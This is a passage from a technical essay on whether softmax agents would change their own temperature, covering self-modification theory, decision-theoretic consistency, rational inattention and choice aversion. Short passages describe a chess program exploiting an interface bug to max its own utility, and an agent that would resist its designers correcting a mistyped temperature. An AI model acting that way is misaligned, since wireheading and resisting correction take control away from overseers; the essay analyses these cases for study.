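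Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that would handle the comparison differently. A hedonistic agent scores the future using the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but expects that modifying itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how the change will affect its behaviour. The table shows how each would score a new temperature if it currently had T = 1 and valued entropy.

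| New temperature | Chance of the better option | Hedonistic score | Ignorant score | Realistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 7.444 | 1.313 | 1.217 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 1.948 | 1.313 | 1.285 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 1.063 | 1.313 | 1.246 |
| limit at 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.313 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent raises its temperature for as long as it can. Its choices become nearly random, while the value it assigns to them keeps rising. Everitt and colleagues prove that hedonistic agents in general do best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 forever, after which it no longer needs to win. Utilities in their model can't exceed 1, so the program reaches the maximum in one step. The soft value has no upper limit, so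 a hedonistic softmax agent would always prefer a higher temperature.

The ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. Everitt and colleagues prove this for their own ignorant agents and consider it dangerous, because an indifferent agent may accidentally make a ruinous modification, such as damaging its own circuits. An ignorant softmax agent might end up at any temperature in the table.

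Only the realistic agent keeps T = 1, and the terms of the offer already require the agent to be realistic. This requirement is reasonable because the present agent chooses the temperature, and a future self's satisfaction counts only as far as the present agent cares about it. Enjoying varied meals doesn't make someone want a drug that would make them crave variety. If they did want their future cravings satisfied for their own sake, that would be part of their present objective, and the scores would change.

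An agent with taste shocks gets the same realistic scores if the change multiplies all its shocks by a common factor. The original shock on the option it would then choose averages exactly H(p), so by its present tastes the new policy is worth E[u] + H(p). Halving its shocks would therefore reduce its average from 1.313 to 1.246. Doubling them would reduce it to 1.285, because the future self would give up too much u for shocks it overrated. The diner might well welcome a kitchen whose dishes really varied more in quality, since they could order the best one each day, but the offer changes only the diner and leaves the food as it is.

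### Why the stability theorem needs another proof

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts later will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The theorem covers only utilities that depend on the history, meaning the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Entropy isn't a feature of that history, so the theorem doesn't directly show that the softmax agent would keep its temperature.

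Suppose an agent that values the entropy of its choices takes the better option. At T = 1, it had a 73.1% chance of doing so, so its choice had some entropy. A maximizer would have left the same record with no entropy. No function of what happened can distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to the agent because it cares about what it might have done. The model of Everitt and colleagues records which policy the agent selects at each step, so one could try to compute the entropy from that. However, they assume that utilities ignore that part of the record. Their policies are also deterministic, so each one has zero entropy in every situation.

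The formula V − T·KL(p‖q) fills the gap for the offer considered here. It gives the present score of every possible policy, including those no temperature would produce, and the agent's current policy alone scores highest. This is stronger in one respect than the theorem, which allows a realistic agent to switch between equally good policies. A softmax agent facing options of unequal value strictly prefers the probabilities it has, though it could still accept faster code that left them unchanged.

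The argument requires the agent to value entropy in its later choices as well as in its present one. An agent that valued entropy only in its present choice would judge its future choices by utility alone, and so would set its future temperature to zero.

Everitt and colleagues also warn that realistic agents may remove randomness that their designers need, such as the occasional random actions an epsilon-greedy agent takes to explore. If exploring lowers expected utility, the agent has a motive to modify itself to stop. The softmax agent has no such motive because its objective rewards spreading probability across actions, as an entropy bonus does in reinforcement learning.

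### Can a mixture be better than its best part?

One might doubt that the agent's objective makes sense, because it seems irrational to prefer a mixture of options to the best option in it. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so, in Icard's argument, choosing at random can at most match the best option.

The doubt applies to an agent that values entropy, but not to the diner, who maximizes utility on each occasion after seeing the shocks. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* links linearity to the independence axiom, which is central to expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a mix of A and a third lottery C to a mix of B and C in the same proportions.

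The softmax agent breaks this rule. When it can have either option for certain, it prefers the better one, which scores 1 while the worse one scores 0. Now suppose the agent will get the better option if a coin lands tails, and must choose in advance what it gets on heads. If it chooses the better option for heads too, it is certain to get that option and scores 1. If it chooses the worse option for heads, it has an equal chance of getting each option and scores 1.193, so it chooses the worse option even though it likes that option less.

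Many people also violate independence, though in a different way. In the Allais paradox, they prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Lotito shows that no assignment of utilities to the three prizes fits both preferences. The violation is common, but it could still be a mistake.

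In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson argue that some violations are reasonable because chances can matter in themselves. They discuss Peter Diamond's example of a decision-maker who must give an indivisible good to Robbie or Bobbie. The decision-maker doesn't mind who gets it, but prefers to toss a coin because that gives both a chance. This preference makes sense if a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. Spreading probability raises entropy in a similar way, since the first small chance given to an option adds more entropy than a later increase of the same size. Bradley and Stefánsson claim only that rationality permits such preferences. An agent that doesn't care about the chances it gives its options wouldn't have this reason to randomize.

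The objection may show that the agent should have had a different objective, but it matters less for predicting what the agent will do. The agent judges the offer by the objective it has, and the maximizer scores 0.313 lower on that objective. The agent would give up its entropy term only if it also cared about satisfying the independence axiom, and E[u] + T·H(p) has no term for that.

### After the draw

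A more troubling objection appeals to the agent's own objective. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe a person who prefers X to Y but would rather toss a coin between them than have either for certain. If the coin selects Y, the person seems to have no reason to accept it, since they could take X.

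Suppose the softmax agent draws an option before acting on it, and the draw selects the option worth 0. If the agent then reevaluates its choices, keeping that option scores 0, switching to the better one scores 1, and drawing again scores 1.313, so it would draw again. It would do the same after drawing the better option, which scores only 1, so it would never finish choosing. If it instead switches whenever it draws the worse option, it always ends up with the better one, which makes it a maximizer even though its temperature hasn't changed.

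Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the best-known reply. The trouble arises from an assumption called consequentialism, which says the agent ignores everything that could have happened but didn't. An agent that values entropy rejects that assumption from the start, because it cares about the whole distribution. As Lotito explains the reply, the agent has consumed the risk it already bore, but that risk is still relevant. When the agent reconsiders, it should apply its original objective to the whole original distribution, including the branch it didn't reach.

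The table applies this to the agent that has just drawn the worse option. The last column gives the score of each response as part of a complete plan, in which the agent keeps the better option whenever that option is drawn first.

| Response to drawing the worse option | Score if the agent forgets the draw | Score of the complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0 | 1.313 |
| Draw once more and accept the result | 1.313 | 1.187 |
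| Switch to the better option | 1 | 1 |

Drawing again after a bad result raises the chance of the better option to 92.8%, more than the agent wanted. Bradley and Stefánsson answer the fairness case in a similar way. If the decision-maker tosses a second time when one particular person wins the first toss, the other person's overall chance becomes three quarters, and the procedure is no longer fair. An agent that scores complete plans therefore has no reason to reconsider the draw.

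Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, only partly accept Machina's reply. They agree that a past risk may matter if it brought a real loss or gain. But they argue that if the option chosen at the start is still available, and nothing new has appeared, the agent has been neither disappointed nor favoured and should choose as it would have at first. Under mild conditions, this requires an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries to be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. An agent that values entropy violates this requirement, because with two options both worth 0, it scores a fair coin flip between them at 0.693 and either option alone at 0.

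Gul and Lantto set aside cases of fairness as perhaps less relevant to rational choice under uncertainty. Their criticism is strongest when the agent simply likes variety, because after the draw it can still take everything it could have taken before. Researchers disagree about how much consistency over time restricts preferences. Dekel and colleagues list results ranging from Machina's, that it places no restriction on them, to Hammond's, that it permits only expected utility. Lotito treats Machina's approach as substantially equivalent to McClennen's "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when it would later prefer something else. Gustafsson (2022) argues against resolute choice in a section of *Money-Pump Arguments*.

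How well the reply works depends on why the agent wants spread. Bradley and Stefánsson find it convincing for fairness, since a decision-maker who overrides the coin takes away a chance someone had already received. They find it weaker for ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the chances themselves. In their example, the agent learns something relevant after planning but before acting, and would have to ignore it to stick to the plan. The hedging agent is in a better position if Nature chose the shocks before the draw. Both options then total 1.313 in the case it fears, and it learns nothing about the shocks from the draw, so it has no reason to prefer either option. The conflict returns if the agent imagines Nature choosing again after the draw. In the worst case, taking the better option would then be worth 1 and keeping the worse one 0.

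Suppose Machina is wrong and the agent would override any draw it disliked. If it foresees this, it knows a coin would be useless to it. Its temperature becomes more valuable, because the noise in a softmax choice acts as the agent chooses, leaving it no time to change its mind between the draw and the act. Keeping T = 1 gives it a score of 1.313, which it couldn't get by tossing coins. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that agents who want to randomize have reason to avoid learning the result too early. With a noisy choice mechanism, they don't have to do anything to avoid it.

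Keeping the randomness works only if the agent can't return to the temperature control after an unwelcome draw. If it could, it would set T to zero and choose again. An agent that expected to do this would leave its temperature unchanged and disable the control.

The agent would also resist other people's attempts to change its temperature. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent opposes changes to its utility function even when its designers specified it wrongly. In the example, the softmax agent would give up as much as 0.313 to prevent its designers from turning it into a maximizer. If they had meant to give it T = 0.5 and entered 1 by accident, it would resist the correction.

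An agent built with T = 2 would also choose to keep its temperature. By its own objective, its present policy scores 1.948, the policy for T = 1 scores 1.895, and a maximizer's policy scores 1. Temperature is then what Yudkowsky calls a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, because agents with different values of T each prefer to keep their own. They are as stable as any maximizer because they too maximize an objective, E[u] + T·H(p), and always taking the option with the highest u would score lower on it.

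## If precision is costly, the agent lowers its temperature as far as it pays

A firm has to hire one of two candidates, one worth 1 to it and the other worth 0, but it can't tell which is which without interviewing them. It interviews for as long as that seems worthwhile, and it hires the better candidate 73.1% of the time. The firm doesn't value variety in its hiring and would prefer to be right more often. It stops at 73.1% because more interviewing would cost more than better hiring would add, so its temperature is set by the cost of being more precise.

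### Softmax from a price on precision

Let q be the agent's default, the probabilities with which it would choose if it made no effort. Suppose it gives up T units of utility for each nat by which its choice probabilities p depart from q. It then maximizes

E[u] − T·KL(p‖q)

Moving a little probability onto option i adds u_i per unit moved, and it adds T log(p_i/q_i) to the penalty, plus a constant that is the same for every option. If the difference between the two were larger for one option than for another, the agent could gain by shifting probability toward the first. At the best p, therefore, every option has the same value of

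u_i − T log(p_i/q_i) = F

Solving for p_i, and choosing F so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p_i = q_i exp(u_i/T) / [q_1 exp(u_1/T) + … + q_n exp(u_n/T)]

F = T log[q_1 exp(u_1/T) + … + q_n exp(u_n/T)]

With an even default, the q's cancel and leave the ordinary softmax rule. F is also the agent's net value, its expected utility minus the penalty, because averaging u_i − T log(p_i/q_i) over the agent's choices gives the objective. At T = 1, the firm's expected utility is 0.731 and its choices diverge from the default by 0.111 nats, so the penalty is 0.111 and the net value is 0.620.

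An agent's default choice can matter as much as its temperature. If an agent at T = 1 would take the better option 10% of the time without deliberating, it takes that option only 23.2% of the time after deliberating.

### What the price buys

The hiring example comes from Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. The agent, which economists call rationally inattentive, starts with beliefs about what each option is worth. It may investigate in any way it likes, but gives up utility in proportion to the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. It then takes the option that looks best. Icard's argument against choosing at random doesn't apply to this agent, because the only randomness is in what it learns.

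Matějka and McKay prove that the agent's choices follow the formula above, with T equal to the price of information. The default q is the agent's average choice frequencies, which it also chooses optimally, given its beliefs and the price. If the options look alike beforehand, q is uniform and the formula reduces to the plain softmax rule.

Prior beliefs can change these probabilities a lot. Suppose the firm starts out 70% confident that the first candidate is better. At T = 1 it still makes the right hire 73.1% of the time, but it now hires the first candidate in 93.3% of cases. When the second candidate is better, the firm hires them only 16.4% of the time. If its initial confidence were above 73.1%, it would hire its favourite every time without interviewing, and so look like a maximizer despite having learned nothing. A firm that was 80% confident would start interviewing only if the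 price of information fell below about 0.72, so a smaller discount wouldn't change its behaviour.

Matějka and McKay explain why the price would be proportional to entropy by imagining an agent that pays for each yes-or-no question it asks. Its cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions. One question with two equally likely answers yields 0.693 nats. The firm in the example buys about a sixth of that, which makes sense only as an average over many hires.

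Ortega and colleagues derive the same objective from the cost of search. They assume that the cost of finding a target depends continuously on the probability that a random draw hits it, that rarer targets cost more, and that the cost of narrowing a search in stages is the sum of the costs of each stage. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is proportional to the log of the expected number of draws.

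They also give a procedure that produces softmax choices without computing any probabilities. The agent draws an option from its default and accepts it with probability exp((u − u*)/T), where u is the option's utility and u* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. At T = 1, the agent in the example always accepts the option worth 1 when it draws it, and accepts the option worth 0 in 36.8% of draws of that option. It inspects 1.46 options on average and chooses the better one 73.1% of the time. The net value equals u* minus T times the log of the expected number of inspections, which here is 1 − log 1.46, again 0.620.

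Ortega and colleagues argue that such an agent can't simply take the option it is most likely to choose, because that would violate its information constraint. The agent never calculates the probabilities. It only draws options until it accepts one, and finding the most likely option would require the search it was trying to avoid.

The logarithm is easier to doubt. If only one option in a thousand is worth 1, a maximizer using this procedure inspects a thousand options on average, which is only 6.9 nats in the formula. If each inspection took separate effort, precision would require far more effort than the formula implies.

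Precision may also take physical or mental effort. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, describe an agent that knows what it wants but must make an effort to avoid mistakes. The agent subtracts the disutility of this effort from its utility. One form of the disutility, which they characterize by axioms, yields the softmax rule. They also adjust the agent's utility for the number of options. For example, if the agent chooses evenly among the options by default, ten options all worth 1 have a net value of 1, because no choice would be a mistake and so the agent needs no effort.

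The way to lower T depends on which of these accounts is right. Better control over its actions would lower T for Mattsson and Weibull's agent, and a more informative interview would lower it for the firm.

### Cheaper precision and harder work

The table compares two changes that have the same effect on the agent's choices. Either one makes it choose as a softmax agent would at the temperature in the first column. In the third column, the penalty for precision stays at 1 per nat, and in the last column it changes to equal that temperature.

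| Temperature | Chance of the better option | Net value at a price of 1 | Net value if the price changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.524 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.592 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.553 | 0.717 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.379 | 0.831 |
| limit at 0 | 100% | 0.307 | 1 |

If each nat of precision reduces net value by a fixed 1, the agent does best by keeping its current temperature. Behaving as if T were 0.5 would raise its expected utility by 0.150 but use another 0.217 nats, so its net value would drop from 0.620 to 0.553. Becoming a maximizer would leave it with 0.307, less than the 0.5 it could get by tossing a coin, which uses no nats.

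If the price of precision falls to 0.5, net value rises to 0.717. More than half of this gain comes from the lower cost of the precision the agent already has. If it still chose the better option 73.1% of the time, that precision would cost 0.055 less and net value would be 0.676. Increasing its precision in response to the new price adds the remaining 0.041.

The same reasoning gives the rate at which net value responds to a small change in price. If T rises by a small amount d, the agent pays d more for each nat it uses, and it uses KL(p‖q) nats. It will also adjust its choices a little, but p was already the best it could do, so a small adjustment has almost no effect on its net value. Therefore

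dF/dT = −KL(p‖q)

Lowering T, the utility the agent gives up per unit of precision, therefore never makes the agent worse off. When T is high, the agent uses almost no precision, so a reduction saves it almost nothing. As T falls, the agent uses more precision, and each further reduction helps it more. Ortega and colleagues describe how the value of a decision rises from the average utility under the default, when T is infinite, to the highest utility available, when T is zero.

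At T = 1, this agent would give up as much as 0.380 to make precision free, while the error-prone agent would give up at most 0.269 for a temperature of zero. Both would gain 0.269 from better choices, but the first agent would also keep the 0.111 it had been giving up for precision.

Like the hedging agent, this agent may choose not to lower its temperature now but still become almost a maximizer later. For this agent, that could happen when someone gives it a faster computer.

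### A fixed budget

Some agents have a limited amount of information to use and pay nothing for using it. Matějka and McKay note that Sims, who introduced rational inattention, worked with a fixed capacity of this kind. The agent maximizes expected utility subject to

KL(p‖q) ≤ K

where K is its budget in nats. The best policy is again a softmax, with T low enough to use up the budget. A budget of 0.111 nats gives T = 1 in the example, and one of 0.328 nats gives T = 0.5.

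Here T is a shadow price, the expected utility the agent would gain per nat if its budget grew slightly. Raising β slightly increases expected utility by the variance of utility times the change in β, and it increases relative entropy by β times as much. The ratio of the utility gain to the entropy gain is therefore 1/β, or T.

This agent already uses every nat it has, because precision carries no penalty within its budget, so it can't lower its temperature by deciding to. It would accept a larger budget until it had 0.693 nats, enough to identify the better of two options with certainty, and from then on it would be a maximizer.

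The price and the budget also lead to different behaviour when the stakes change. If the better candidate becomes worth 10, a firm that pays 1 per nat investigates much more and makes the right hire 99.995% of the time. With a budget of 0.111 nats, the firm is still right 73.1% of the time, and only its shadow price changes, from 1 to 10.

### Where the agent stops

So far someone else has set the price of precision or the budget for it. In *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020), each player in a game first chooses an inverse temperature β, at a cost, taking the other players' behaviour as given. Everyone then plays by the softmax rule at the β they chose.

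With a single agent and no opponents, the first stage is an ordinary problem in stopping. Suppose the options are worth 1 and 0, and each unit of β costs 0.05. Another small unit raises expected utility by the variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance of taking the better option, so the agent stops when

p(1 − p) = 0.05

This gives p = 94.7% and β ≈ 2.89, a temperature of about 0.35. For an agent that started at T = 1, the change would add 0.094 to the precision penalty and 0.216 to the expected reward. Raising β to 10 would nearly eliminate errors, but the total penalty would be 0.5, so the agent would do only as well as if it chose at random with no penalty.

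The agent lowers its temperature further if it spends on precision once and uses it for many choices. With 100 such choices, it stops when p(1 − p) has fallen to 0.0005, at β ≈ 7.6, and it chooses the better option 99.95% of the time. With 10,000 choices, it stops at β ≈ 12.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of choices adds only about 2.3 to β, so the agent spends slightly more as its mistakes become very rare. An agent that expects a long future therefore has good reason to become nearly a maximizer early on.

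The agent has even more reason to lower its temperature if it also pays for information at each choice. Suppose T is now the price per nat, and the agent can raise 1/T by one unit at a cost of 0.05, perhaps by getting a faster processor. For a single choice, it stops at T ≈ 0.31 and is right 96.4% of the time. For 100 choices, it stops at T ≈ 0.027, where it would err less than once in a quadrillion choices. It lowers T beyond the point where it needs more accuracy because each reduction still lowers the cost of the information it uses.

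### Buying precision against an opponent

In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side, and the other wins 1 if they differ. Against an opponent who plays heads half the time, heads and tails are equally good, so precision has no benefit, and neither player would give up any winnings for it.

Friedman uses a generalized version, in which the prizes can be unequal, to show how the model's predictions differ from those of the usual model, which fixes precision. A calculation illustrates one difference. Suppose the matcher wins 4 for matching on heads, everything else stays the same, and precision costs each player 0.05 per unit of β. The matcher chooses β ≈ 2.08 and plays heads 74% of the time. The opponent chooses β ≈ 1.72 and plays heads 30% of the time. If both played perfectly, the figures would be 50% and 20%. The opponent's prizes haven't changed, but the matcher's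 larger prize makes the matcher predictable, so the opponent gains more from precision. A model that gives both players the same fixed β can't capture this response.

Gressani (2015), in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, had earlier proposed a model with the same name, in which players put effort into being rational until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. In a simulation of a two-player game repeated 100 times, both players' β rose quickly and then fluctuated between about 1.5 and 2.5. This plateau is weak evidence about real players, because Gressani assumed that extra rationality brings diminishing rewards and that each player's level of rationality moves toward their rival's.

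Instability can also limit precision, even when precision has no cost. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2023) models players who become more precise with experience, but only while play is stable enough to learn from. In some games, greater precision makes play cycle, because each player overreacts to the other's last move. Precision then stops rising at the point where play would become unstable. In games that stay stable at every level of precision, Compte expects players to become very precise.

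Compte's model also predicts the same behaviour when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, which agrees with experiments by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. A fixed softmax temperature can't explain this. Friedman, in *Stochasticity in Games*, likewise finds that noise in players' beliefs accounts for the effects of larger payoffs better than noise in their actions does. These results count against a fixed penalty per nat of information, under which people should take more care as the stakes rise. They fit more easily with a fixed limit on information, since an agent already at its limit can't use more when the stakes rise.

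### Whether it ever reaches zero

With a positive price T per nat, the agent never quite becomes a maximizer. Moving from an even default to complete certainty between two options takes only 0.693 nats, so the total cost is finite. But the marginal cost of raising the probability p of the better option is T log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. The marginal benefit stays at 1, so the cost of raising p further exceeds the benefit before the agent reaches certainty.

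van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, build this feature in from the start. Their players "rationally choose to make mistakes", because the authors assume that avoiding mistakes altogether is infinitely costly. Each player picks an intended action and a probability of slipping, and slips less often when a slip would lose more or when control is cheaper. With one of their cost functions and the options worth 1 and 0, a player whose slips land on either option equally often would take the worse one 8.3% of the time if the weight on effort were 0.1. At a weight of 0.01 the figure would be 1.0%.

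Easier control doesn't always bring a player close to perfect play, however. In one game, the first player needs to be careful only because the second might slip. As control becomes easier for both, the second player slips less often, so the first has less to lose from a mistake. Because that expected loss shrinks as fast as the effort of being careful, the first player's error rate never approaches zero.

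With a different cost function, the agent can become an exact maximizer. According to *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), an agent whose information cost is based on entropy gives every option it considers some probability in every state of the world, whereas quadratic costs produce an exact threshold. Suppose the penalty for moving from an even split to a probability p of taking the better option is 2T(p − ½)². The marginal cost at p = 1 is then only 2T. At T = 1 the agent takes the better option 75% of the time, much as before, but at T = 0.5 or below it takes it every time. The claim that a costly-precision agent only approaches the maximizer therefore depends on the marginal cost of precision becoming very high near certainty. This is true of relative entropy but may not be true of a particular machine.

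### Deciding how much to think

All these calculations assume that the agent finds its best level of precision without effort. Matějka and McKay's firm pays for interviews, but it works out which interviews to hold without effort. If finding the best precision also takes thought, the agent has to decide how much thought to give it, and that decision takes thought too.

Ortega and colleagues think this regress refutes the idea that an agent could cope with its limits by reasoning about them. Subtracting a penalty for thinking from utility gives a new objective, which is usually harder to maximize perfectly than the original. They accept that an agent may reason about its own thinking, but reject this as an explanation of how it copes.

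In their alternative, the agent works on the problem without weighing costs, producing better and better answers until something interrupts it at a moment it can't foresee. It then acts on the best answer so far. An observer could describe the result as a compromise between utility and the cost of thought, and could assign the agent a temperature, but the agent never chose one. It has no stopping point of its own, so if interruptions came later, it would get closer to the best option.

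The regress is less of a problem for an agent that accepts an approximate β. In the single-choice example, the best β is 2.89, which leaves the agent with 0.803 after costs, compared with 0.781 at β = 2 and 0.782 at β = 4. If the agent knows from experience that the best β lies between 2 and 4, it can pick any value in that range and lose at most 0.022, so finding the exact value is worth no more than that.

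## Why the answers differ and how to tell which applies

An agent that wants varied choices keeps its temperature T, while an agent penalized for precision prefers a lower one. The first maximizes E[u] + T·H(p). The second, if its default is an even split over n options, maximizes E[u] + T·H(p) − T log n. The extra term doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't change which probabilities are best in a single choice. It does depend on n and T, so the two agents can disagree about which menu they would rather face and whether T should fall.

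### A parameter for disliking choice

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, built a family of agents around this constant. Their agents choose over several periods, and a choice today can determine tomorrow's menu. With the temperature fixed at 1, the agent values a future menu at the highest attainable value of

E[u] + H(p) − κ log n

The last two terms together are the "adjusted entropy", and κ (kappa) measures the agent's aversion to choice. At κ = 0, the agent gets the full benefit of entropy. At κ = 1, the adjusted entropy is the negative of the relative entropy from an even split, so the agent is penalized for every nat of precision. For any κ, the adjusted entropy equals (1 − κ) times the entropy minus κ times that relative entropy, so values between 0 and 1 combine a preference for randomness with a penalty for attention.

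Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that three descriptions of this agent always lead to the same choices:

- **Taste shocks:** the agent sees a Gumbel shock to each option before choosing, and subtracts κ log n from the value of the menu.
- **Adjusted entropy:** the agent picks its probabilities to maximize the expression above.
- **Weights:** the agent chooses each option in proportion to a weight, exp(u), and values a menu at the log of the total weight minus κ log n. At κ = 0 it therefore ranks menus by total weight, and at κ = 1 by average weight.

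This equivalence limits what we can learn from an estimate of κ. An agent with κ = 1 might lose utility by using attention, or it might enjoy its taste shocks but also incur a penalty for considering more options, which reduces the benefit.

One of their examples is a student who can start work now or go to college and then choose between two jobs. Suppose all the jobs are equally good, college is as pleasant as work, and the student values next period's utility at 0.9 of today's. At κ = 0, the student goes to college with probability 65.1%, because college leads to a choice. The probability falls to 50% at κ = 1 and 34.9% at κ = 2.

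More generally, an agent with n options wants another one only if it would then choose the newcomer with probability greater than

1 − [n/(n + 1)]^κ

At κ = 0 this threshold is zero, so the agent accepts any addition. At κ = 1 the threshold is 1/(n + 1), an even share. Suppose an agent has one option worth 1 and could add another worth 0, which it would choose 26.9% of the time. It accepts if κ is below 0.452 and declines if κ is above it. The same cutoff applies to a reader choosing between subscribing to a magazine, which commits them to reading every issue, and deciding issue by issue. If they would skip 26.9% of the issues when deciding issue by issue, and price doesn't matter, they will usually subscribe when κ is above 0.452.

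### How value changes with temperature

To let the temperature vary, multiply the adjusted entropy by T. The value of a menu is then

V = T log[exp(u_1/T) + … + exp(u_n/T)] − κT log n

The first part is the soft value, which rises with temperature at the rate H(p). The second part reduces that rate by κ log n, so

dV/dT = H(p) − κ log n

Entropy lies between 0 and log n, so raising the temperature never lowers the agent's value at κ = 0 and never raises it at κ = 1. For example, with two options worth 1 and 0 at T = 1, the agent's value changes with temperature at a rate of 0.582 for κ = 0 and −0.111 for κ = 1, although both agents take the better option 73.1% of the time.

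An agent that merely makes mistakes has no fixed κ. It values only expected utility, which changes with temperature at the rate −Var(u)/T², or −0.197 in the example. It therefore favors lowering T, as the κ = 1 agent does, but for a different reason and by a different amount.

The formula for dV/dT applies when T is a fact about the agent's situation, such as how much its tastes vary or how much effort precision takes. If a change would rewrite the agent's objective instead, the agent judges the change using its present T. On a given menu, κT log n is then the same for every policy and cancels out, so the agent prefers its present probabilities whatever its κ. An agent with κ = 1 therefore welcomes a change that makes precision take less effort, but declines to work harder when precision takes as much effort as before. An agent with κ = 0 has no reason to welcome either change.

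Agents between the two extremes can prefer both higher and lower temperatures to their current one. At κ = 0.5, the example menu is worth 0.967 at T = 1, 0.890 at T = 0.5, and 1 in the limit at zero. At T = 1, this agent would refuse to halve its temperature but would accept a small increase or an offer to remove the randomness completely. An agent with κ = 0.6 would decline to add the option worth 0 to its menu, but once it had both options, it would still gain from a slightly higher temperature. Disliking a larger menu therefore doesn't always mean wanting a lower temperature.

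We can infer κ from choices between menus, but not T. Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out that a separate noise parameter would add nothing to their model, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of utility to noise. An agent's temperature therefore depends on the unit of utility we pick, however many periods we observe.

Whether an agent would prefer a lower temperature depends on the unit of utility. For an agent with κ = 0, halving T with utilities fixed lowers the value of the example menu from 1.313 to 1.063. Doubling the utilities with T fixed produces the same choices as halving T, but raises the value to 2.127. The question therefore has an answer only if something outside the agent fixes the unit, such as an amount of money that the agent values equally before and after the change.

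### Six offers that separate the explanations

The table gives each agent's response to six offers. All the agents have T = 1 and would follow the softmax rule in a single choice. The costly-precision agent has κ = 1. The numbers are changes in value, measured by each agent's own objective.

| Offer | Makes mistakes | Has taste shocks | Wants spread | Pays for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an option worth 0 to one worth 1 | Declines (−0.269) | Accepts (+0.313) | Accepts (+0.313) | Declines (−0.380) |
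| Add an exact copy of its only option | Indifferent | Indifferent if both copies share a shock | Accepts (+0.693) | Indifferent |
| Remove an option worth −4 and keep one worth 1 | Accepts (+0.033) | Declines (−0.007) | Declines (−0.007) | Accepts (+0.686) |
| Make information about options worth 1 and 0 cheaper | Accepts if it misreads the options | Has no use for it | Has no use for it | Accepts (+0.097 at half price) |
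| Let it revise its choice | Switches if it now sees a mistake | Keeps its choice while its tastes last | Keeps its choice if it judges complete plans | Keeps its choice unless it learns more |
| Sell it a fair coin flip between options worth 1 and 0 | Declines | Declines | Pays up to 0.193 if it can't randomize alone | Declines |

Adding a copy of an option can help distinguish taste shocks from a desire for spread. A diner with taste shocks gains nothing from a second identical bowl of soup, because their appetite for both is the same. An agent rewarded for entropy gains 0.693 (ln 2) by choosing evenly between the bowls, provided its objective counts them as two options. The test works only if the copies share their taste shocks. In the taste-shock form of Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model, each copy has its own shock, so the second bowl would be just as valuable as it is to the entropy-rewarded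 agent.

How much an agent would give up to have a terrible option removed can show whether its randomness comes from mistakes or from a penalty on precision. An error-prone agent would give up little to remove the option worth −4, because it would hardly ever choose that option. The κ = 1 agent would give up far more, because it starts from an even split and needs almost 0.693 nats of precision to avoid the option. But not every agent that has to spend resources on information would give up so much. If Matějka and McKay's firm already knows that a candidate is terrible, it can ignore them without interviews, so it would give up nothing to have them withdraw.

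Offering an agent information about its own utility can be a misleading test. A hedging agent expects no gain from learning its utility, but it would stop randomizing if it learned it. A tester should therefore record both whether the agent accepts the information and what it does afterwards.

Another test is whether the agent prefers to choose now or later. Suppose it must pick between two options, worth 1 and 0, and will receive its pick next period. It values next period's utility at 0.9 of today's and can choose in either period. With κ = 0, choosing now is worth 1.241 and choosing later 1.182, so it chooses now, because it enjoys choosing and is impatient. With κ = 1, choosing now is worth 0.548 and choosing later 0.558, so it puts off the effort of choosing.

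This test depends on whether the taste shocks apply to actions or only to immediate outcomes. Fudenberg and Strzalecki attach a shock to every action, even one whose consequences come later. If the shocks affected only immediate outcomes, the agent would never prefer a smaller menu or an earlier choice. *Dynamic Random Utility* (2019) shows that a specification of shocks widely used in empirical work conflicts with Bayesian rationality and can make an agent act as if more options were harmful. Someone who used that specification could mistake a feature of the model for a preference of the agent.

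The tests also need many trials if the agent chooses between menus as noisily as it chooses from them. An agent with κ = 0 would accept the option worth 0 only 57.8% of the time, and one with κ = 1 would accept it 40.6% of the time, so a few dozen offers could easily give the wrong answer.

### Asking people the same question again

Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how many people hold each combination of preferences for larger or smaller menus and for earlier or later decisions. Experimenters have more often studied repeated questions, coin flips and revisions.

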